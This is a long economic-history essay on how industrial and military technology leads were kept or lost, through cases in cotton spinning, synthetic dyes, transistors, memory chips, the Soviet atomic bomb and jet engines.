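These cases are a limited test of the model because Bessen and Nuvolari chose them knowing that sharing had occurred. A stronger test would include industries where an old technology survived for decades but firms kept their improvements secret. Sharing could also have ended for other reasons, such as the steelmakers' growing interest in market power. Still, the cases show that firms can tell competitors a great deal and remain very profitable for a decade or more.

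### When secrecy holds

Secrecy is most useful for a method that its owner can profit from without showing it to anyone. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, drug companies considered secrecy effective for 68 percent of their new processes, and makers of miscellaneous chemicals for 76 percent. Printers and publishers considered it effective for 20 percent. Secrecy should also suit a technique for training AI models, since its developer can sell access to the model without publishing the technique.

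A firm that relies on secrecy also has to keep the people who understand the method. Alexander Holley, an engineer who helped bring Bessemer steel to the United States, was one of three or four people in the country who could build and run a Bessemer plant. The shortage of such people kept many firms out of the industry. But Holley provided plans for six mills and consulted on two others, so his knowledge didn't protect any of those mills from competition with the others.

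Even perfect security can't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently. In a survey by Levin and colleagues, respondents rated a firm's own research as the most effective way to learn about a competitor's technology. If several strong competitors are already close to a solution, secrecy may keep the leader ahead only until they reach it themselves.

That may be enough for a firm like the tile maker, which only needs its lead to last until it has recovered its research costs. A government trying to keep a weapon from an enemy needs the secret to last much longer, so it must restrict more people for more years.

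Secrecy also works better for a firm that has little to learn from its competitors. Francis Cabot Lowell, who founded the Boston Manufacturing Company, offered another mill owner a trade. Lowell's company would inspect and copy the mill's machinery, and the mill could use the company's patented looms and copy one of its other machines. Lowell would have had much less to offer if he had insisted on keeping his machinery secret.

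## Industrial leads that were lost: textiles, dyes and semiconductors

Lowell learned how power looms worked by touring British mills around 1811. At the time, Britain banned exports of textile machinery and forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. It eventually lost its lead in cotton textiles anyway, and lost its lead in synthetic dyes much sooner. American firms later lost their lead in memory chips. In all three industries, rivals learned the leader's basic methods well before they could compete with it.

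### How cotton spinning left Britain

In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France each spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year, compared with 85 million in Bengal. British inventors then built machines that let one worker spin many threads at once. By 1790, Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, an early type of these machines, and France had about 900, according to *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015).

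Foreign customers shared in the gains long before foreign manufacturers did. The real price of fine yarn fell to a tenth of its earlier level in about ten years, and Britain exported more than half of its cotton output. Hand spinners couldn't compete at those prices.

Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and kept some restrictions on machinery exports until 1843. In 1786, the manufacturers Joseph Smith and Robert Peel expected other countries to obtain the machinery eventually, but did not fear the competition because British firms had more experience using the machinery.

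Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which spins yarn between rollers, in Britain in 1769. Before 1785, three mechanics were building roller-spinning machines in France. The French government sent spies to Britain, paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders and subsidised the machines they sold. In Toulouse, the entrepreneur François Bernard Boyer-Fonfrède recruited 12 engineers from Britain to build a mill that employed more than 500 people. Once the engineers had finished, a firm in Aix hired three of them and a firm in Gironde hired another.

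France copied Britain's spinning machine within 16 years, but after 37 years it still had not matched Britain's results. Just before Napoleon's blockade of British goods in 1806, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. France had blueprints and a few good teachers, but most of its spinners had little practice.

Samuel Slater, who built the machines for the first successful water-powered cotton mill in the United States, had served an apprenticeship in an English mill before he emigrated in 1789. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought spinning machines, but nobody could run them profitably. Slater built new ones that worked, and the mill started production in 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's patent. Francis Cabot Lowell, a merchant, had seen British looms only as a visitor, so he needed a skilled mechanic, Paul Moody, to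 help him design one.

### Time to learn behind a blockade

French spinners blamed British competition for their slow progress. Juhász used the Napoleonic Wars to test whether they were right. The wars disrupted trade with Britain from 1803, and in 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe altogether. Smugglers still brought them in, but by longer routes through places such as Gibraltar, Malta and the North Sea island of Heligoland. The detour was much greater for the north of the French Empire, where goods had previously come straight across the Channel, than for the south. Northern spinners therefore gained far more protection, for reasons unrelated to how promising their businesses were.

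Juhász measured how far each French department was from London by the cheapest route still open, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average rose from 379 kilometres to 1,055. She then compared the spinning capacity of 88 departments in 1803 and 1812, using the equation

S = α + δ + γ ln D.

Here S is a department's number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants, and D is its effective distance from London. The term α allows for permanent differences between departments, and δ for changes that affected all of them. The estimate of γ was about 33, so a department whose effective distance doubled would have gained about 23 more spindles per thousand inhabitants than one whose distance stayed the same.

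Across the empire, the number of spindles grew from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, most strikingly along the Channel. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which had less trade with Britain to lose, showed no such pattern. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. In the published version of the study, Juhász (2018) found that the better-protected regions had higher industrial output per person up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

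French firms had been able to copy British spinning machines for a generation, but Napoleon's blockade of British trade let them sell expensive yarn while they learned to make it more cheaply. Napoleon hardly meant to help them, since he disliked the industry's dependence on imported cotton and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead.

The study compares regions, so it can't establish how much France as a whole gained. France also kept tariffs on British cotton goods after the wars. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a post on the economic history blog Pseudoerasmus (2016), notes that the French cotton industry was still strikingly backward around 1860 and suggests that this long protection was partly to blame. But French exports of cotton goods grew substantially after 1815, including relative to Britain's, which is hard to explain if the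 mills survived only because of tariffs.

Protection didn't have the same effect everywhere. An embargo and the War of 1812 sharply cut American imports of manufactured goods between 1807 and 1815, but *Trade disruptions and early US industrialization* found little change in the trend of industrial growth. Juhász doubts that her result carries over to the present. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), she says that multinational firms now move technology and people between countries much more easily, so a follower may be able to catch up much faster.

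### Technical books in Japan

Japan had a more basic difficulty than France because few technical books were available in Japanese. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025), which used a search of library catalogues in 33 languages, found that 84 percent of the world's technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who could read only Arabic had 71 technical books to choose from, and Japanese readers were not much better off. Translators first needed new vocabulary, because Japanese had no words for things like the steam engine.

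Ishikawa Masatatsu, the founder of Japan's first mechanised cotton mill, had access to an English book on cotton spinning that his lord owned. He could read Dutch but not English, so he waited a year for a Dutch translation. His mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired him as an adviser and 98 years after Arkwright's patent.

The Japanese government set up the Institute of Barbarian Books, which published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. A much larger dictionary with many technical terms followed in 1871. Translators built new words from familiar Chinese characters, such as *denshin* (telegraph), which combines "electric" and "message". Japanese had been gaining about 100 new words a year, and by the 1870s it was gaining more than 1,000.

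Government employees also did most of the translating. Private publishers had little reason to pay for it, since a competitor could paraphrase a translation and sell it as its own. Translators put only 8 Western technical books into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but the total had reached 608 by 1900. By 1890, there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French.

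Manufactured goods' share of Japanese exports then tripled between 1883 and 1896. To see whether the books had contributed, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry stood to gain from British technology. They compared the words in an industry's technical manuals with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852, using a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

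The measure compares two texts by their lists of word frequencies, a and b. It is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Textiles scored high and charcoal scored low.

Between 1880 and 1910, if a Japanese industry scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, its exports grew 12 percentage points faster a year and its productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The relationship appeared in Japan only from the 1890s, after the flood of technical books. It was weaker in regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, and on average absent elsewhere.

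The timing and the comparison with other regions strongly suggest that the books mattered. They can't have been enough by themselves, since British laboratories failed to build a TEA laser using only published papers. Japan also invested in schools and hired foreign experts, and several large spinning mills ran their own training schools. Juhász and colleagues consider written knowledge necessary but not sufficient.

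The mills' textbooks were mostly translations of catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British machinery maker. After Parliament lifted its export restrictions, firms like Platt could profit by equipping the foreign competitors of British mills.

By 1910, Japan's textile mills produced 96 percent as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills produced 98 percent as much. The figures for China were 79 and 66 percent. These comparisons don't account for how many workers the mills employed, but they suggest that some followers learned to run the machines much better than others.

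### Why Germany took over synthetic dyes

In 1856, William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old chemistry student in London, was trying to make the malaria drug quinine from a coal-tar chemical and got a purple dye instead. He patented it in Britain, built a factory and sold the colour as mauve. Britain had plenty of coal tar for making synthetic dyes and the world's largest textile industry to use them, but German firms had overtaken British ones by the end of the 1870s. By 1914, German firms made well over three-quarters of the world's supply.

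Patents did not protect Britain's lead in dyes. Perkin failed to obtain a valid French patent, and Germany had no national patent law until 1877, so German firms could legally copy most foreign dyes.

Many of the people who understood dye chemistry were German. Perkin's teacher, August Wilhelm Hofmann, returned to Germany in 1865. Heinrich Caro spent several years with a dye maker in Manchester before he went home and led research at BASF, one of the largest German dye firms. Britain did not have enough chemists of its own to replace them.

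Johann Peter Murmann's history of the dye industry, *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2003), attributes Germany's success to how its firms and universities strengthened each other. German universities trained large numbers of organic chemists, and the dye companies hired them. Professors and companies then lobbied together for more research funding and a patent law that suited them. Many German dye firms failed, but the survivors built research laboratories that searched systematically for new colours, and large factories and sales forces to profit from them.

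Being first with mauve gave Perkin little advantage over firms organised like this. A dye maker needed a steady supply of new colours, and Perkin was one chemist with one factory. He sold his business in 1874. British cloth makers benefited from the change because they could buy better and cheaper dyes from Germany than at home.

### What American firms got from German patents

German firms were nearly as dominant in the United States, where they received 70 percent of the patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. During the First World War, Congress let American firms use enemy-owned patents that contributed to the war effort, and in November 1918 it confiscated all enemy-owned patents. The government's licensing agency, the Chemical Foundation, licensed 727 of the more than 4,500 seized chemical patents to 326 American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922.

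Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used the seizure to measure what a follower gains from legal access to the leader's inventions. American firms had licensed German patents in 336 of the 7,248 narrow US Patent Office subclasses in the study. Tariffs and better scientific education affected all of the subclasses, so a difference between licensed and unlicensed ones was more likely to come from the licences.

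American inventors went on to patent about 20 percent more in the licensed subclasses. French inventors, who couldn't obtain these licences, showed no such increase. American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields where they expected to sell a lot. But they also seem to have picked fields where they were especially weak, which would make the estimate too low.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cincophen by following a confiscated German patent, and failed. BASF had left critical information out of its patent on the Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms needed almost ten years to reproduce it. Using the inventions was therefore the best way to learn from them. Moser and Voena found that a licence taken by the American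 company Du Pont had about four times as large an effect on Du Pont's later patenting as a licence taken by another firm.

German firms were selling and patenting in the United States again in the 1920s. The seizure doesn't seem to have discouraged German research. Baten, Bianchi and Moser linked American licensing to a 28 percent increase in invention in Germany. American firms had become much better at organic chemistry, while the German industry remained inventive.

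### Bell gives the transistor away

In 1947, researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built the first working transistor. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, as vacuum tubes did, but are much smaller and more reliable. From 1952, Bell helped others catch up by licensing its transistor patents to any firm for $25,000 and offering a training course for the firms' engineers.

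Much of the reason was political. The US government had sued in 1949 to break up AT&T's group of companies, the Bell System, and Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high prices. But *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) also quotes an account of internal memos in which Bell's engineers hoped to benefit from other companies' improvements. AT&T was the country's biggest user of telephone equipment, so it would benefit from a better transistor whoever invented it. The Cornish mine owners had a similar reason to share their engine designs.

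Licensees soon made products that Bell did not. Sony, then a small, struggling Japanese company, bought a licence in 1953. By 1957, it had released a pocket radio that eventually sold more than 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, began working with transistors at one of Bell's training courses. Texas Instruments hired the Bell scientist Gordon Teal and released the first American pocket transistor radio.

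Nagler and colleagues compared Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field that received the same number of citations before 1952. After licensing began, later inventors cited Bell's patents much more than the others. Firms that attended the courses had the largest proportional increase in inventions, but firms that did not attend accounted for most of the total increase. A later cut in the licence fee had no further effect, so the price seems to have mattered less than Bell's willingness to license everyone on the same terms.

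AT&T settled the lawsuit in 1956 with a consent decree. The company kept its businesses together but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimated that inventions building on these patents increased by 17 percent over the next five years. Young companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their inventions building on the patents rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, old companies. Bell built on its own patents less than before, but this decline was smaller than the increase from others. It also shifted its research towards telecommunications, the one business it could still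 enter.

There was no such increase in telecommunications, the field of 42 percent of Bell's patents. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by others, so a rival could use Bell's inventions for free but had no one to sell telephones to. In the published version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Bell kept its lead where it controlled access to customers, which rivals needed as well as the free patents.

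### Japan overtakes America in memory chips

In 1970, the American company Intel introduced the first commercially successful DRAM, the type of chip that computers use for their working memory. American firms led the market for most of the decade. Japanese electronics companies then invested heavily in factories and joined a government-supported research programme. By the mid-1980s, they made most of the world's DRAM, and in 1985 Intel stopped making it. The American government negotiated a trade agreement with Japan the following year, but Intel did not return to the DRAM market.

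Japanese firms' skill at using other people's technology may be part of the explanation. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, asked 30 pairs of similar companies, one from each country, how much time and money they needed to develop new products and bring them to market. Japanese firms needed about 25 percent less time and 50 percent less money when they based a product on technology from outside the firm than when they used their own. American firms took almost as long and spent almost as much with outside technology as with their own. The two countries' firms did not differ significantly in time or cost when they relied on their own technology.

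Mansfield had earlier found that imitation cost American firms about 65 percent as much as innovation, but that study compared an imitator with the original innovator, whereas this one compared a firm's imitations with its own inventions. American firms in the later study saved time and money while developing a product from outside technology, then lost the advantage while bringing it to market. They tended to spend heavily on marketing, while Japanese firms tended to spend heavily on redesigning the product and making it more cheaply.

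Mansfield found the same preference in another sample of 100 firms. Japanese firms put 44 percent of the cost of a new product into tools, equipment and factories, compared with 23 percent for American firms. They also spent about two-thirds of their research money on better processes and one-third on better products, while American firms did the reverse.

The companies came from chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and other industries, so the averages may not describe chip makers. In chemicals, Japan had no significant advantage. Some of the figures also depended on executives' guesses about their foreign rivals. In the larger survey behind the study, Japanese firms estimated Japan's lead in development time at 18 percent, while American firms estimated it at 6 percent.

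Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow looked at DRAM directly in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using quarterly data on individual firms from 1974 to 1992. A chip factory wastes a large share of its early output and improves with practice. Irwin and Klenow estimated that costs fell by about 20 percent each time a firm's experience doubled. Firms also learned from each other's production, but a chip they had made themselves taught them about three times as much as a chip made by a rival. A firm's effective experience is then roughly

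E = own output + (rivals' output ÷ 3),

where output means all the chips of that type made so far.

Suppose a leader has made 30 million chips and its only rival has made 6 million. Because each firm also learns from the other's production, the leader's effective experience is 32 million chips and the rival's is 16 million. The leader has made five times as many chips but has only twice the experience, so its costs are 20 percent lower. If the two firms had learned nothing from each other, the leader's costs would be about 40 percent lower.

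Chip makers learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, so an American leader's experience helped Japanese firms as much as it helped other American firms. Little of what firms learned carried over from one generation of chips to the next, so a company that led in one generation had to rebuild much of its advantage when the next arrived a few years later.

Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others. This is compatible with Mansfield's results, because Mansfield measured the work before a product first went on sale, while Irwin and Klenow measured how costs fell once production was under way. Japanese firms could have been better at getting a borrowed design into production but no better at improving it afterwards.

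Japan did not keep this lead for long. By the early 1990s, Samsung of South Korea was the world's largest DRAM maker.

### What the former leaders kept

The cases of cotton, dyes and memory chips are famous partly because the leaders lost, so they don't show how often leaders lose. They leave out leads that lasted, including some in military technology. Studying only Japan could also make the spread of British spinning methods seem inevitable, when most of the world had not mastered them by 1910. The studies of the blockade and the seized patents are less vulnerable to this selection problem because they compare regions or fields that gained an advantage with others that did not.

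Losing a lead also didn't make the former leaders poor. By Angus Maddison's estimates, British income per person rose by about half between 1870 and 1913, while Germany was taking over the dye industry, and was still about a third higher than Germany's in 1913. British exports of cotton cloth kept growing until 1913, more than a century after Slater opened his mill. American income per person was still over a fifth higher than Japan's in 1990.

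National averages don't show losses in particular places, and Britain might have been richer still with a strong dye industry. Lacking one also made it more vulnerable, because its textile mills depended on Germany for most of their dyes when war broke out in 1914.

Some of the firms that lost did well by moving to other products. Intel concentrated on microprocessors after it left the memory business, and by 1992 it was the world's largest chip maker.

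## Military leads: the atomic bomb and the jet engine

The United States protected the atomic bomb with measures that no chip maker has, including secret laboratories, press censorship and the death penalty for spies. It tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy about 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. The American lead over China in fighter engines has lasted much longer, even though engineers can buy a jet engine and take it apart.

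### Guessing when the Soviet Union would catch up

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, so a country must separate it from the rest or make plutonium from the rest in a reactor. Both methods need large amounts of ore and an industry to process it. Americans trying to predict the first Soviet bomb therefore had to judge Soviet mines and factories as well as Soviet physicists.

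Two historians have collected many of the predictions, Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
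| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| American intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | August 1949 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most likely mid-1953 |

The CIA issued the last of these forecasts five days before the Soviet test. *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014) reports that President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement.

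Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and that these were less accurate. Unlike most other forecasters, Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust had bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and expected them to solve the scientific problems quickly.

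Groves was right about the obstacles. The shortage of uranium and ruined heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But he didn't allow for how much Stalin would take from a poor and exhausted country to overcome them. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the project, as the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany.

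The CIA had a good clue that the Soviet Union had found more uranium. In 1947, an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no likely use except refining uranium, and the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union didn't have that much ore, and the CIA's analysts trusted the surveys.

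Forecasters who gave the same number of years often meant different things by "having the bomb", which could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, testing one weapon or owning a stockpile. Some people also kept saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without noticing that their predicted date had moved later.

Soviet planners expected a bomb too early. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project, first promised one for 1947, but the test took place in 1949. The CIA had predicted a date nearly four years after that.

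### What the Soviet project borrowed

Soviet physicists were working on an atomic bomb before they had any American secrets. By June 1941, Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. They based the calculation on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, who had also used it to persuade the British government that a bomb was feasible.

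Spies sent the resulting British report to Moscow in October 1941, but the Soviet government did nothing with it for about a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov read the report in late 1942 and realised that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought.

The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the British mission at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The simplest atomic bomb is a gun that fires one piece of fissile material into another. Fuchs told the Soviets that plutonium made in a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons for this design, so the chain reaction would start early and the bomb would fizzle. The Americans had to use implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with carefully shaped explosives. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time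 we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the implosion bomb in June 1945.

The Soviets had other sources besides Fuchs. In 2019, historians identified Oscar Seborer as a fourth Soviet spy in the American project, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). *Notes on Dark Sun*, excerpts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports in the secret police's safes after the war.

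Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff where this information came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings as if they were his own ideas, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and his colleagues then did the research themselves. This slowed the project but protected it against false information.

The most valuable information the Soviet Union gained about the atomic bomb may have been the public fact that it worked. Before August 1945, the Soviet project was still a laboratory effort, and its leaders had recently asked for only about 400 more staff. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the Soviet Union's highest priority. He now knew that a huge investment could produce a weapon.

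The American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, in August 1945. It disclosed that the project had produced both uranium-235 and plutonium. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the report and Fuchs's information together gave Soviet scientists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. They concentrated first on plutonium, which was fortunate because their separation plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

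The Soviet Union took about 200 German specialists, including Nikolaus Riehl, who helped set up production of uranium metal. A Soviet search party in Germany also found 100 tons of uranium oxide. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

### How much time the spies saved

Historians agree that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb but differ on how much. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, puts their usual estimate at one to two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Khariton, who led the design work, said that Fuchs's information barely reduced the number of experiments, because the Soviet team had to repeat all the American ones. He had some reason to play down the spies' contribution, since his team's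 reputation was at stake.

The answer depends on what was holding the project up. The team needed both a working design and enough plutonium, so the time to the first bomb was

T = max(D, M),

where D is the time needed for the design and M is the time needed to make the material. Suppose that M was four years. If the design would have taken five years without Fuchs, his information saved one year. If it would have taken three and a half, it saved nothing.

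Making plutonium was probably the slower task. The Soviet Union had little uranium at first and had to shut its first production reactor for a year. But stolen information about reactors could also have shortened this work, and it may have mattered more than the famous drawing of the bomb.

In September 1951, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design with a yield of 38 kilotons, nearly twice that of its 1949 copy of the American bomb. Khariton's team had been working on its own design before it decided to make the copy. Copying may have delayed that design by diverting the team's effort, or sped it up through what the team learned. The 1951 test is therefore consistent with copying having saved about two years, but does not prove it.

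### Later nuclear powers

MacKenzie gives approximate dates for later nuclear programmes:

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years behind the US | First hydrogen bomb test | Years behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
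| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 29 | – | – |

Pakistan first tested a nuclear bomb in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa had a weapon by 1979 but later dismantled its arsenal, and Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons.

Most of the longer lags are due to later starts. China tested a bomb 19 years after the United States, but had been working on it for only about nine years. Most countries never tried, so the slow spread of nuclear weapons reflects politics as much as technology.

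Even so, no country has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. The imitators in Mansfield's study needed less time on average than the innovators, but Britain and the Soviet Union, which were trying to copy the American bomb, took longer than the Americans had. Both countries also had fewer resources, so this doesn't mean that copying was as hard as inventing.

Hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion, followed a different pattern. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while the Soviet Union, Britain and China took three to five.

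The Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb is less clear than the table suggests. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts the first Soviet test only nine months after the American one. But the 1953 Soviet bomb used a less powerful design that was hard to enlarge. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb, the type the Americans had tested in 1952, until November 1955. The lag was therefore nine months or three years, depending on whether the 1953 bomb counts as equivalent.

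The philosopher Nick Bostrom included both bombs in a table of strategic technology races in *Superintelligence* (2014), as evidence on whether one project could gain a decisive advantage over all others. The table also covers space launches, where the runner-up often followed more closely. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. Famous races between two superpowers are a small sample, and an unusual one because each side was spending heavily to catch the other.

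### Whether a drawing is enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that bomb designers rely on tacit knowledge. If this knowledge exists only in people, they reasoned, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the last designers retire. A later government would have to relearn much of the work, even if it had kept all the documents.

Los Alamos needed far more of this practical knowledge than its founders expected. In 1942, its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing the bomb. By 1945, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and firing all the detonators at almost exactly the same moment.

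Nuclear weapon designers still depended on judgement in the late 1980s, even though their computer programs contained as many as a million lines of code. Some told Mackenzie and Spinardi that the programs accounted for at most 95 percent of the physics, and sometimes only half. A new designer took five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything designers knew into a secret textbook but gave up.

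Britain's bomb team lacked important knowledge even though it included people who had worked on the original. More than 20 members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory. Collins found that contact with successful builders was essential for copying a laser, and the British had plenty of such contact. But each member had seen only part of the work, and none knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. The blocks of shaped explosive shrank unevenly as they set, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

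Later programmes struggled even when they had detailed plans or modern equipment. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a tested design, yet Pakistan needed several years to master implosion. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs, but by 1991 it had neither enough fissile material nor a finished bomb design. Its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

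MacKenzie acknowledges several problems with this evidence. Each new nuclear country had to produce fissile material as well as design a bomb, so we can't tell from the length of its programme how long the design took. The American designers also had a motive to stress judgement and experience, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. And nearly every country's first test worked, which would be surprising if copying were extremely hard. An exception is North Korea's first test, ten years after MacKenzie's book, which was a partial failure.

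The Nth Country Experiment is a more direct challenge to the argument. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design a bomb from public information. After about three years, they produced an implosion design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work. But they never had to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, the jobs that gave the British so much trouble.

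Later countries seem to have needed years of work and thousands of staff to acquire the tacit knowledge for building an atomic bomb, but this did not stop any rich country that was determined to build one. That knowledge is also easier to acquire now, because a country can learn to handle uranium from its nuclear power industry and to shape explosions from making anti-tank weapons.

### Why the monopoly did not become control

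For four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it never forced the Soviet Union to stop building its own, partly because it had so few. According to David Alan Rosenberg's 1982 study of declassified records, it had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The air force also had few aircraft that could carry them. An attack on this scale would have killed many people but might not have defeated a country that had just lost about 27 million people and kept fighting.

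The United States also knew too little about where its targets were. It had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and when the CIA began dropping recruits there in 1949, Soviet forces arrested almost all of them at once. American planners could not be confident that an attack would destroy the Soviet bomb project, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response.

American leaders also chose not to use their monopoly to issue an ultimatum. They demobilised most of their army after 1945, and few voters wanted another war. In 1946, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening war to force an agreement, but Truman did not adopt the idea.

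The government might have considered this more seriously if it had known how little time it had. Waiting looked safe because forecasts predicted a Soviet bomb in 1953.

Stalin expected the United States to try to intimidate him and decided that any sign of weakness would encourage it. In 1948, while only the United States had the atomic bomb, he blockaded West Berlin. Holloway says Stalin did not expect an American attack and saw the next great war as 20 or 30 years away.

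The Soviet test ended the American monopoly, but the United States kept its lead. According to an American estimate held by the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union would have about 100 bombs during 1953. The United States had more than a thousand by the end of that year. The extra bombs added less to American power over Soviet decisions than one might expect from their number, because even 100 bombs could do enormous damage.

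### The jet engine

A first atomic bomb only has to work once and can waste most of its plutonium, whereas a fighter engine has to run reliably for thousands of hours and weigh as little as possible.

Early jet engines were fairly easy to copy. Britain sold the Soviet Union Rolls-Royce Nene engines soon after the war, and Soviet engineers made their own version. By November 1950, MiG-15 fighters with engines derived from the Nene were fighting American jets over Korea.

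Modern jet engines are much harder to copy. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas can produce more thrust from an engine of the same size, so designers make the gas hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single metal crystal with tiny channels for cooling air, then coat its surface. A rival can cut a blade open to see the channels and analyse the metal, but this reveals much less about how to cast thousands of blades without defects.

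Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons in general have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. They contrast China's fighter aircraft troubles with Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that made older ones obsolete in 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later.

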